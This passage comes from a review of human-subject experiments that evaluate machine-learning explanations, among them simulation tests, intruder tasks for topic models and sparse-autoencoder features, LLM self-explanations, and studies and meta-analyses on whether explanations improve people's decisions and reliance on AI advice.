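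The team wrote the rules by hand and varied their length, the number of new concepts, and how often the conditions that applied to the alien appeared in them. Length ranged from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 items in each recommendation. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the participant had to work out before applying a rule. In three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked whether a suggested one fitted, and said whether that would change if one fact about the alien changed.

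Each of the three variations had one experiment about food and one about medicine. The team recruited 150 people online for each experiment. Of the 900 recruits, 367 remained after the team excluded those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on a single question.

New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds in all. Greater length added around 10 seconds, and repetition added at most a few. Many people who design such models had worked on reducing the overlap between rules, which is much the same as reducing repetition, the factor that slowed people least. The team had expected that giving a new concept its own name and line would help, but it made people slower than leaving the concept inside a longer rule, by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one.

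None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. With a strict time limit, the same complexity might have lowered accuracy. People did make significantly more mistakes when answering questions about a changed fact than when choosing a recommendation. Participants could see the whole model throughout, so the experiments did not measure simulatability gain. They measured how much effort it took to follow a model, only among people who could already do so.

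### A clear model and its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked whether people who can predict a model also use it better. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, who estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment. Some people's model used only two of them, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others' used all eight. Half of each group could see how the model calculated the price, and the other half saw only the result. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

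The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price after rounding, so the groups differed only in how the model looked. In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and estimated the selling price themselves.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted it best, as expected, since they could calculate its output themselves. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model made the worst predictions, worse even than people who saw no workings. Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model deviated from its prices as much as people with the opaque eight-feature model did, although accepting the model's price would have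 made them more accurate.

The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would follow a bad prediction. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,516,000, which is far too high. People who could see how the formula worked gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

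In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates. The difference in how much people corrected the model's mistake disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that people who had just predicted the model's high price were also reluctant to move far from it. In the fourth experiment, they used only the two-feature version and no longer asked participants to predict the model's price. People who saw the workings again corrected the mistake less, but the difference was not significant when a warning pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Since the effect occurred even when nobody had to predict the model, distraction seems the better explanation.

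All the traps relied on one flaw, the high price the model put on an extra bathroom, so the experiments do not show that transparency hides mistakes in general. Transparency helped the researchers find the flaw, since they designed the traps by looking at the model's formula, but it did not help participants who were busy estimating prices. If an experiment had measured only how well people predict the model, the clear two-feature version would have scored best and this problem would have gone unnoticed.

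### Comparing five methods

Hase and Bansal used their procedure to compare five kinds of explanation. These were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule; a prototype method, which shows a similar past example; a decision-boundary method, which changes the input step by step until the output flips; and a composite of all four. They tested the explanations on the income model and on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which brought the number of tests to 39. Together, the participants made 2,166 predictions.

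The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns of numbers combine forward and counterfactual simulation, and the last two combine the film reviews and the income data.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
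| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME on the income data and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. The average baseline on the income data was 70.7%, so LIME's normalised gain was about 38%. That is large but uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the raw gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. If no explanation had any effect, twenty comparisons would still produce about one significant result by chance. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals. The experiment is better evidence that large gains are uncommon than that LIME and prototypes work.

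One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows that an explanation can be correct and still not help people predict the model. The model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" led to a positive rating. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other edits, and the model rated it negative. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so participants could not use it for the new one. Across all methods, 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right. The changed sentence also ended with "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. Predicting the model's response to nonsense is a strange test of whether someone understands how it treats real reviews, though Hase and Bansal defend such inputs on the grounds that the model has to respond to them somehow.

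Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model produced its output. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, although the composite did not clearly help anyone predict the model. On film reviews, the researchers estimated that people who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 were between 2.9 percentage points less likely and 5.2 percentage points more likely to predict correctly. The range for the income data was almost the same. Ratings may be modestly related to correct prediction, but these results don't support using them in place of the prediction test.

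### Heat maps for images

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on image models, with 1,150 people recruited online, of whom 723 passed the checks. They compared six methods that produce heat maps showing which parts of an image matter most to the model. In the first of three tasks, the model told huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow. In the second, it told apart leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot distinguish by shape. In the third, it often confused two kinds of fox. The researchers balanced the model's right and wrong outputs in the first and third tasks, but not in the leaf task, because they expected no one to know the right answers there.

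Each person completed three rounds, each with five teaching images and seven test images, and saw explanations only during the teaching. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's output in the last round, for three of the six methods. Saliency marks the pixels the output is most sensitive to, SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over slightly altered copies of the image, and Grad-CAM marks broader regions.

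| Shown during teaching | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Placebo heat map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM worked very well on the dogs, where its normalised gain in the last round was 57%. A map that highlights the snow makes the model's rule obvious. On the leaves, SmoothGrad had a normalised gain of 36%, although by Colin and colleagues' ratio it improved accuracy by only about 10%. Over all three rounds, three methods were significantly better than no explanation on the dogs and three on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad was significantly better on both. No method helped with the foxes.

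The team's explanation is that a heat map shows which part of an image affects the model's output but not which feature of that part matters. If the map highlights a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the model responds to its length, colour or shape. The methods did help less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, but this evidence comes from only three tasks, so the explanation is a plausible guess. The team also found that a common formal measure of faithfulness, which removes the most important pixels and records how far the model's score falls, did not predict which methods helped people.

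The placebo group's results only partly support Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People who saw the placebo did a little worse overall than those without explanations on the dogs and the foxes, but a little better on the leaves. The placebo results do show that the large gains on the dogs did not come only from people paying more attention to coloured pictures.

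### When language models explain their own answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a language model's rationale for one answer helps people predict its other answers. They used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For each question they collected two kinds of rationale: step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before it answered, and a justification that it wrote afterwards.

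In the first phase, participants saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw the model's rationale for its original answer. In one case, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, citing their shape, their weight and the purpose of an award. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone altered them to match real pins in size, shape and weight. The rationale supports either answer, depending on which of its reasons matters most.

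The participants were 28 university students who volunteered, most of whom used language models often. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the rationales, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 15 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Hong and Roth call the accuracy gain modest but still conclude that the rationales help people. The rise in confidence is more striking, because people's predictions hardly improved. Some participants even switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up.

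Hong and Roth reported gains separately for the two kinds of rationale when language models were the judges, but not when people were. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained 30.2 points on average from step-by-step rationales and 31.5 from justifications written after the answer. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained 14.9 and 15.6 points. For these judges, reasoning written before the answer was therefore no more useful than a justification written after it.

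These gains are far larger than the human gain of 2 points, partly because people had to guess every time, while the judges could reply that they were unable to guess. Hong and Roth counted that reply as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, with GPT-4's step-by-step rationales and follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mostly because it guessed on 91.4% of questions instead of 56.6%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it could not guess, it would have scored about 69% without rationales and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

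The judges were also poor at matching individual people's predictions. The weaker judge agreed with the human participant 60.1% of the time without rationales and 59.1% with them. The stronger judge's agreement averaged about 57% in both phases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

The choice of follow-up questions also affected the results so much that a researcher could make the same rationales look useful or useless by changing the questions. Hong and Roth compared seven ways of writing them. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, people predicted 76% of the answers without a rationale and 82% with one. When it reversed an assumption, as in the bowling example, they predicted only 36% without a rationale and 40% with one, worse than guessing at random. When language models wrote the follow-ups freely, rationales barely improved people's predictions.

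### What a good score shows

People can predict a model correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose a lending model refuses applicants from certain districts, and most of the applicants from those districts in the test also have low incomes. A participant who believes the model refuses people with low incomes will score well. Counterfactual simulation could expose the mistake, but only if the researcher includes a case that changes an applicant's district but not their income. An explanation that offered a rule of thumb about income would also raise people's accuracy on these cases, even though the model never uses income.

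One remedy is to ask participants how they think the model works. *GANterfactual* reports an experiment in which laypeople predicted a medical AI's output and also described its reasoning in their own words. The researchers scored the descriptions separately, and people described the reasoning correctly significantly more often after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing either of two kinds of feature attribution. Scoring descriptions takes more work and judgement than counting correct predictions, and it requires the researcher to know how the model works.

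Simulation also doesn't test whether people can tell if the model is right. A participant can predict every refusal without considering whether the applicant would have repaid. Colin and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it lets them test explanations of models that are often wrong. But the people who learned that their model took snow as a sign of a wolf did not have to say whether that rule was sensible. The apartment experiments show that helping people predict a model does not always help them judge it, since the display that made the model easiest to predict also made people less likely to correct its worst prices.

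A low score is also ambiguous. An explanation might reveal that the model misread one applicant's income. The loan officer should then ignore that recommendation, but may be no better at predicting the model's next one.

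## Choosing, matching and spotting the odd one out

In some tests of explanations, participants choose the better of two explanations, find the item that does not belong in a group, or match new examples to old ones, instead of predicting the model's output. Laypeople can do these tasks quickly, and some of the tasks also work for explanations of a single part of a network. However, a high score means something different in each task.

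### Choosing between two explanations

In a *forced choice*, a participant sees two explanations of the same output and must pick the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this a "basic face-validity test made quantitative" in the first version of their paper, *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. The test measures how reasonable an explanation looks. If participants have no preference, they should pick each explanation about half the time, as long as the researcher varies which one appears first.

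Neither choice is wrong, so a high score shows only that people prefer one explanation. If 80% choose explanation A over explanation B, they find A more plausible, but B may be terrible, and both may be unfaithful. People would probably choose Jacovi and Goldberg's rigged heat map over a faithful but messy one whenever the model was right. According to *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), early studies of image explanations typically asked participants which explanation seemed more reasonable, or which model seemed more trustworthy.

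### Finding the word that does not belong

The intruder test, which has a right answer, began with *topic models*. These find topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, in a large collection of documents. There is no official list of topics to check against, so researchers usually judged a topic model by how well it predicted the words in documents it had not seen. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the topics made sense to people.

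Participants saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the *intruder*, was improbable in that topic but common in another, so that it would not stand out just for being rare. Given *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people pick *apple*. Given *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, they can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six. The score for a topic, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is:

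precision = number of people who chose the intruder / number of people who saw the words

Eight people judged each set of words. If six found the intruder, the precision would be 6/8, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.17 on average, but eight people guessing would still reach 3/8 or better about 13% of the time. A single topic's score is therefore rough, and averages over many topics are more reliable.

One topic from *New York Times* articles contained *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight people chose *taxis* as the odd one out, but the model had put that word in the topic, so the precision was at most 1/8. People who guess at random would also score low, but they would not agree with one another. Researchers can therefore learn more from which wrong word people chose than from the score alone.

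Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that often appear together, was usually the best at predicting unseen documents, but people found its intruders least often. Models that predicted better tended to have lower precision, so researchers who chose models by statistical fit may have been choosing less coherent topics.

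The test itself may explain part of the correlated model's poor result. Chang and colleagues point out that the intruder might come from a closely related topic, which would make it hard to spot even when the other five words belong together.

A second task tested whether the model had assigned the right topics to a document. Participants read a title and the first few sentences, saw four topics, and chose the one that did not belong. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The score takes account of how bad each mistake was:

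score = average over people of log(share of the true intruder / share of the chosen topic)

A topic's share is the proportion of the document that the model assigned to that topic. Someone who finds the intruder scores log(1), or 0. Someone who picks a topic with a 20% share when the intruder has 1% scores about −3, using natural logarithms. If six out of eight people are right and two make this mistake, the document scores −0.75. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly.

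Doshi-Velez and Kim class the intruder test as a kind of forward simulation, because participants have to tell the model's real output from a corrupted version. But participants in a forward simulation have to learn how the model behaves, whereas anyone who knows what animals are can pick *apple* out of a list of animals. A high score on the intruder test therefore shows that the model's groups resemble groups people already have in mind.

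### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues wanted tests that had right answers and would work for any form of image explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 in total. Of the four methods they tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match regions of the image to *prototypes*, small pieces of training images that the model treats as typical of a class. The methods explained models that identify bird species, a task few participants could have done themselves, and the researchers hid the names of the species.

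In the *agreement task*, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the *distinction task*, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. The table shows the results for birds.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen when the model was right | Correct species chosen when the model was wrong |
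|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

When two further studies with pictures of everyday objects are included, participants believed on average 71% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. But people may accept most predictions even without explanations, and Kim and colleagues had no group that judged predictions that way, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

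The distinction task makes people compare explanations, which should reduce this bias. With Grad-CAM, participants did well when the model was right but no better than guessing when it was wrong, which is when users most need help. When asked which of the four species the model had chosen, they identified 53.6% of its wrong choices, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The heat maps often helped people identify the model's choice without helping them see that it was wrong.

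The two prototype methods rely on people seeing the same resemblances as the model, but for ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's was only 0.06. Participants also had an easier task than real users would. A full ProtoTree explanation can involve ten decisions, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues had participants make only the last two.

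Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it. A forced choice between having explanations and not having them would have made these methods look successful.

### Matching pictures to a unit

Researchers use similar tasks to test explanations of parts of a network. An image network contains many *units*, each of which computes a number, its *activation*, from the image. One way to explain a unit is to show photographs that activate it strongly. Another is *feature visualisation*, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to raise the activation as high as possible. These images are often striking, but researchers disagreed about how much they reveal.

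Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested both kinds of picture on people. They used feature maps from Inception V1, an image network that many interpretability researchers had studied. A feature map is a set of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

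In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images. A second experiment, with 23 people, had the same result and showed no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With only one reference image, people were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 65% if it was synthetic.

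These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to let people do as well as possible. One of the two new photographs activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly. A score of 92% does not mean people could predict how strongly an ordinary photograph would activate the feature map.

Photographs may also have had an advantage, since the reference and new images came from the same collection. If a feature map responds to fur and the reference photographs all show dogs, a participant who just picks the dog will be right. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a stricter version of the task with 191 online participants. Both pictures in a pair were the same photograph, with a patch covering a different part of each. Picking the dog no longer works because the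 dog is in both pictures, so participants need some idea of which part the unit responds to.

### Finding the text that does not belong to a feature

Neurons in language models often respond to several things that seem unrelated, so many researchers study *features* instead. They train a second model, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Tests of these features usually begin with a written description of each one, so a low score could mean either a confusing feature or a bad description.

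Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test so that it needs no description of the feature. The judge sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that does not. Highlighting marks the activating words in the four texts and random words in the intruder. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

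Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves. On 56 features from a small language model, their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the texts that activated a feature most strongly. Their accuracy was over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. When a language model did the same test, its scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.85.

The result suggests that many features have a pattern that people can recognise, even if they can't put it into words. But two interpretability researchers are not typical participants, and they saw several sets of texts for each feature, which gave them a chance to learn. They shuffled the order to limit this. The random highlighting might also have made some intruders easier to spot, since a highlighted comma looks odd beside four highlighted verbs.

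The number of features that pass also depends on the threshold researchers set and which features they sample. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an intruder test, also with a 20% chance level, on 141 features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Only 61 features scored significantly above chance, and about seven would be expected to do so by luck. For their main results, the researchers used a stricter threshold of 50% accuracy. They had also shifted their sampling away from features that are active very often, because almost none of those were clearly interpretable.

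### Who judged the neurons in the 2026 claim

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative directions of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

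Cammarata attributes these numbers to "preliminary audits" and warns that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. The more detailed tests used AI systems as judges. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that in one test, AI agents wrote new texts from descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons. For the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron strongly did so, compared with 11% of similar texts meant not to. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on a related model, reports that a "judge model" given descriptions told passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

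These results show that descriptions predict neurons well, but they don't measure whether people understand the neurons. An intruder test with people might give a lower figure. One of Cammarata's neurons first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". Someone shown three texts containing "iy" or "diy" and a fourth that read "do it yourself" could easily take the fourth for the intruder. Cammarata would count the neuron as understandable because each step follows from the one before.

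### Why coherent examples can mislead

As in the prediction tests, people can be right for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to snow, and most of the snowy photographs in a collection show wolves, people who wrongly believe the unit detects wolves will still nearly always pick the right photograph. A collection that included snowy streets and ski slopes would expose the mistake. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that, in earlier research, explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

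Synthetic images can mislead in a similar way. A unit in Inception V1 seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a pointed V shape, which foxes' faces and some flames also have, and that round shapes suppress it. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！* that the network had learned from so many pictures of cats and dogs that the program making the synthetic images tended to add whiskers and fur. Anyone who saw those images would naturally have described the unit as an animal detector.

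Most tests also concentrate on the strongest activations. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters who did not know which method had produced each feature decided whether its behaviour had an explanation, looking particularly at the examples that activated it most. Weaker activations can look different. When Paulo and Belrose mixed one text that activated a feature weakly with four that activated it strongly, a language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If features meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have done little better than guessing.

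A result from Tigges and colleagues partly supports this focus on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. At least in that model, predictions seem to depend mostly on the strong activations, so a description that covers only those may be good enough for many purposes.

Even a perfect description of what activates a unit leaves out how the unit affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes a language model more likely to produce the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off. A person could pick out every intruder among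 the texts that activate this neuron without knowing how the output would change if it were switched off.

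## Measuring decisions made with an explanation

For people who act on a model's advice, such as loan officers, the most direct test of an explanation is whether they make better decisions with it.

In the standard experiment, a researcher divides participants at random into three groups and gives them all the same cases. One group decides alone, one sees the model's advice, and one sees the advice with an explanation. The researcher knows the right answers and counts how often each group reaches them. The loan-approval experiment by Cau and Spano followed this plan, with four kinds of explanation.

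If people given both advice and an explanation do better than people deciding alone, the advice may be the whole reason. To find the effect of the explanation, the researcher has to compare them with people who saw the advice without it.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had invented the rest. The model classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

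| What people saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heat map of important words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw both the verdict and the heat map did 21.4 points better than people deciding alone. The heat map added only 10.6 of those points, and the verdict accounted for the rest.

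The size of the effect also depends on what the plain advice includes. One sentence about the model's accuracy helped slightly more than the heat map did, although the sentence was the same for every review. If Lai and Tan had included that sentence in the plain advice, the heat map might have added little.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An explanation can change people's decisions a great deal without changing their accuracy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish two mistakes that people make with advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. As rates, they are:

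over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

Suppose people decide 100 cases with two options each, such as lend or refuse, and the model is right on 80 of them. The table shows what might happen when the researcher adds an explanation.

| | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
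| Correct recommendations followed, out of 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Agreement with the model | 68% | 76% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 72% |

The explanation makes people agree with the model in eight more cases. Four of those recommendations are correct and four are wrong, so accuracy stays the same. Over-reliance rises by 20 points and under-reliance falls by only 5, but the two changes cancel out because correct recommendations are four times as common. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are correct, then:

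accuracy = *q* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − over-reliance)

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. With plain advice, people in the example rejected 20 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones. Suppose an uninformative explanation leads them to accept half of each. They get ten more cases right and six more wrong, so their accuracy rises from 72% to 76%. Accepting more advice indiscriminately raises accuracy whenever most of the advice that people reject is correct, which is likely if the model is much better at the task than they are.

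Much of the heat map's benefit in the hotel experiment may have come about this way. People who saw the heat map followed 78.7% of the model's verdicts and were right 72.5% of the time. If they had followed the same share of verdicts at random, they would have been right 71.2% of the time. They followed correct verdicts more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

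### When people are as accurate as the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in many earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, the AI alone was more accurate than people who used its advice. Participants would have done best by always agreeing with the AI, so any explanation that made them agree more was likely to look helpful.

To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. For the reviews, they paid a bonus to anyone who was right more than 90% of the time, which nobody could earn by always following the AI. Each condition had about 100 people.

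The plain advice included the AI's confidence, so the experiment tested whether explanations help people who already see that confidence. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's advice and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. When the screen also highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the test questions either. On the reviews, highlights one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than automatic ones.

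Explanations still affected people's decisions. On the beer reviews and the test questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, much as in the example of 100 cases. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

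### Why highlights helped with fake reviews but not with sentiment

Hullman and colleagues reanalysed both experiments with their decision-theoretic measures. In the hotel experiment, heat maps raised accuracy by 0.10 (10 percentage points) compared with plain advice, and similar reviews raised it by 0.08. Lai and Tan had also shown one group heat maps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 0.07. Hullman and colleagues estimated the effects of four kinds of explanation for beer reviews and for book reviews, and all eight estimates were between −0.02 and 0.01.

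Hullman and colleagues attribute the difference to what people could already do without explanations. People who judged the hotel reviews alone did no better than chance. Even with the model's advice, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reasoner could gain from the text, which left a lot of room for improvement. But most people can tell whether a beer review is positive, and the explanations in the beer-review experiment added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Hullman and colleagues say their analysis would have predicted the failure in advance, and they recommend first testing a sample of people without explanations.

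This is good advice, but it does not explain why random highlights helped. Randomly chosen words carry no information about whether a review is fake or how the model judged it, so they can't have given people anything they lacked. Yet they produced about two-thirds of the real heat map's gain. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.07 to 0.13 for the real heat map and 0.03 to 0.10 for the random one, also overlap.

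Persuasion better explains most of the gain. Lai and Tan found that random highlights also made people follow the model more, and in the hotel experiment following it more helped. It helped much less with the beer and book reviews, where the AI was no better than the average person. The real heat map may have added some useful information, since people followed the model significantly more with it than with random highlights. But the two experiments differ both in how well people did alone and in how much better the model was, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

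### Results across many experiments

Most experiments have given results closer to the sentiment study. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them counted right and wrong decisions and put different people in each condition. Haag left out studies in which participants predicted the model's output instead of making a decision.

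Haag compared results across different tasks using the *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People scored 0.52 higher with explained advice than with no advice (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than with unexplained advice (0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects are about 5 points and 1 point.

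Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the experiment began. In studies at low risk, explanations added 0.05 to plain advice, which was not statistically significant. They added 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the 0.28 could partly reflect the tasks they used. Riskier studies also didn't have larger effects when Haag compared explained advice with no advice. There, the low-risk studies had the larger effect, at 0.62 compared with 0.37. Still, the low-risk studies are the best guide, and their interval for the effect of explanations, −0.04 to 0.14, rules out a large average benefit in tasks like these.

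The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so Haag's result does not contradict the benefit that Cau and Spano seemed to find on their loan screens.

The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. Haag estimated that 50% of the variation in the effect of adding explanations to advice was due to something other than sampling error. The figure was 86% for the effect of explained advice compared with no advice. A designer therefore can't assume that the average effect applies to a particular system.

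Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, set a higher standard by asking whether people using AI do better than the people or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by an effect size of 0.64, although there were signs that journals had favoured positive results of this kind. People with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an effect size of 0.23.

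The AI's explanations had no significant effect on either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give explanations less attention. Their evidence on this point is weaker than Haag's, because some of their comparisons were between experiments with different tasks and participants, whereas Haag compared groups within the same study. But in both reviews, explanations made little difference on average.

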